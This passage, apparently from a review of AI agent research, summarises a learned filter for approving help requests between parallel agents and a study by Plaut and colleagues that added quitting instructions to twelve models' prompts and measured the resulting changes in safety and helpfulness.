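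*Ask on Demand* (2026) trains a separate filter to approve or deny requests for help between agents that work in parallel. The training labels come from comparing outcomes with and without the help. A request is labelled worth approving if the help raises the team's reward, or if it leaves the reward unchanged and lowers the remaining cost. The labels depend on these outcomes rather than on whether the situation was unusual, so the developer needs tasks that can be run and scored both with and without help.

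An even simpler approach is to tell the agent that it may stop. Plaut and colleagues added instructions for when to quit to the prompts of 12 language models and tested them on 144 simulated tasks. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. The method requires no fitting and no threshold, but another language model rated each run to produce the outcome labels. The test also doesn't separate the effect of allowing the agent to quit from the effect of reminding it to be careful. Plaut plans to compare the prompt with one that mentions safety but not quitting.
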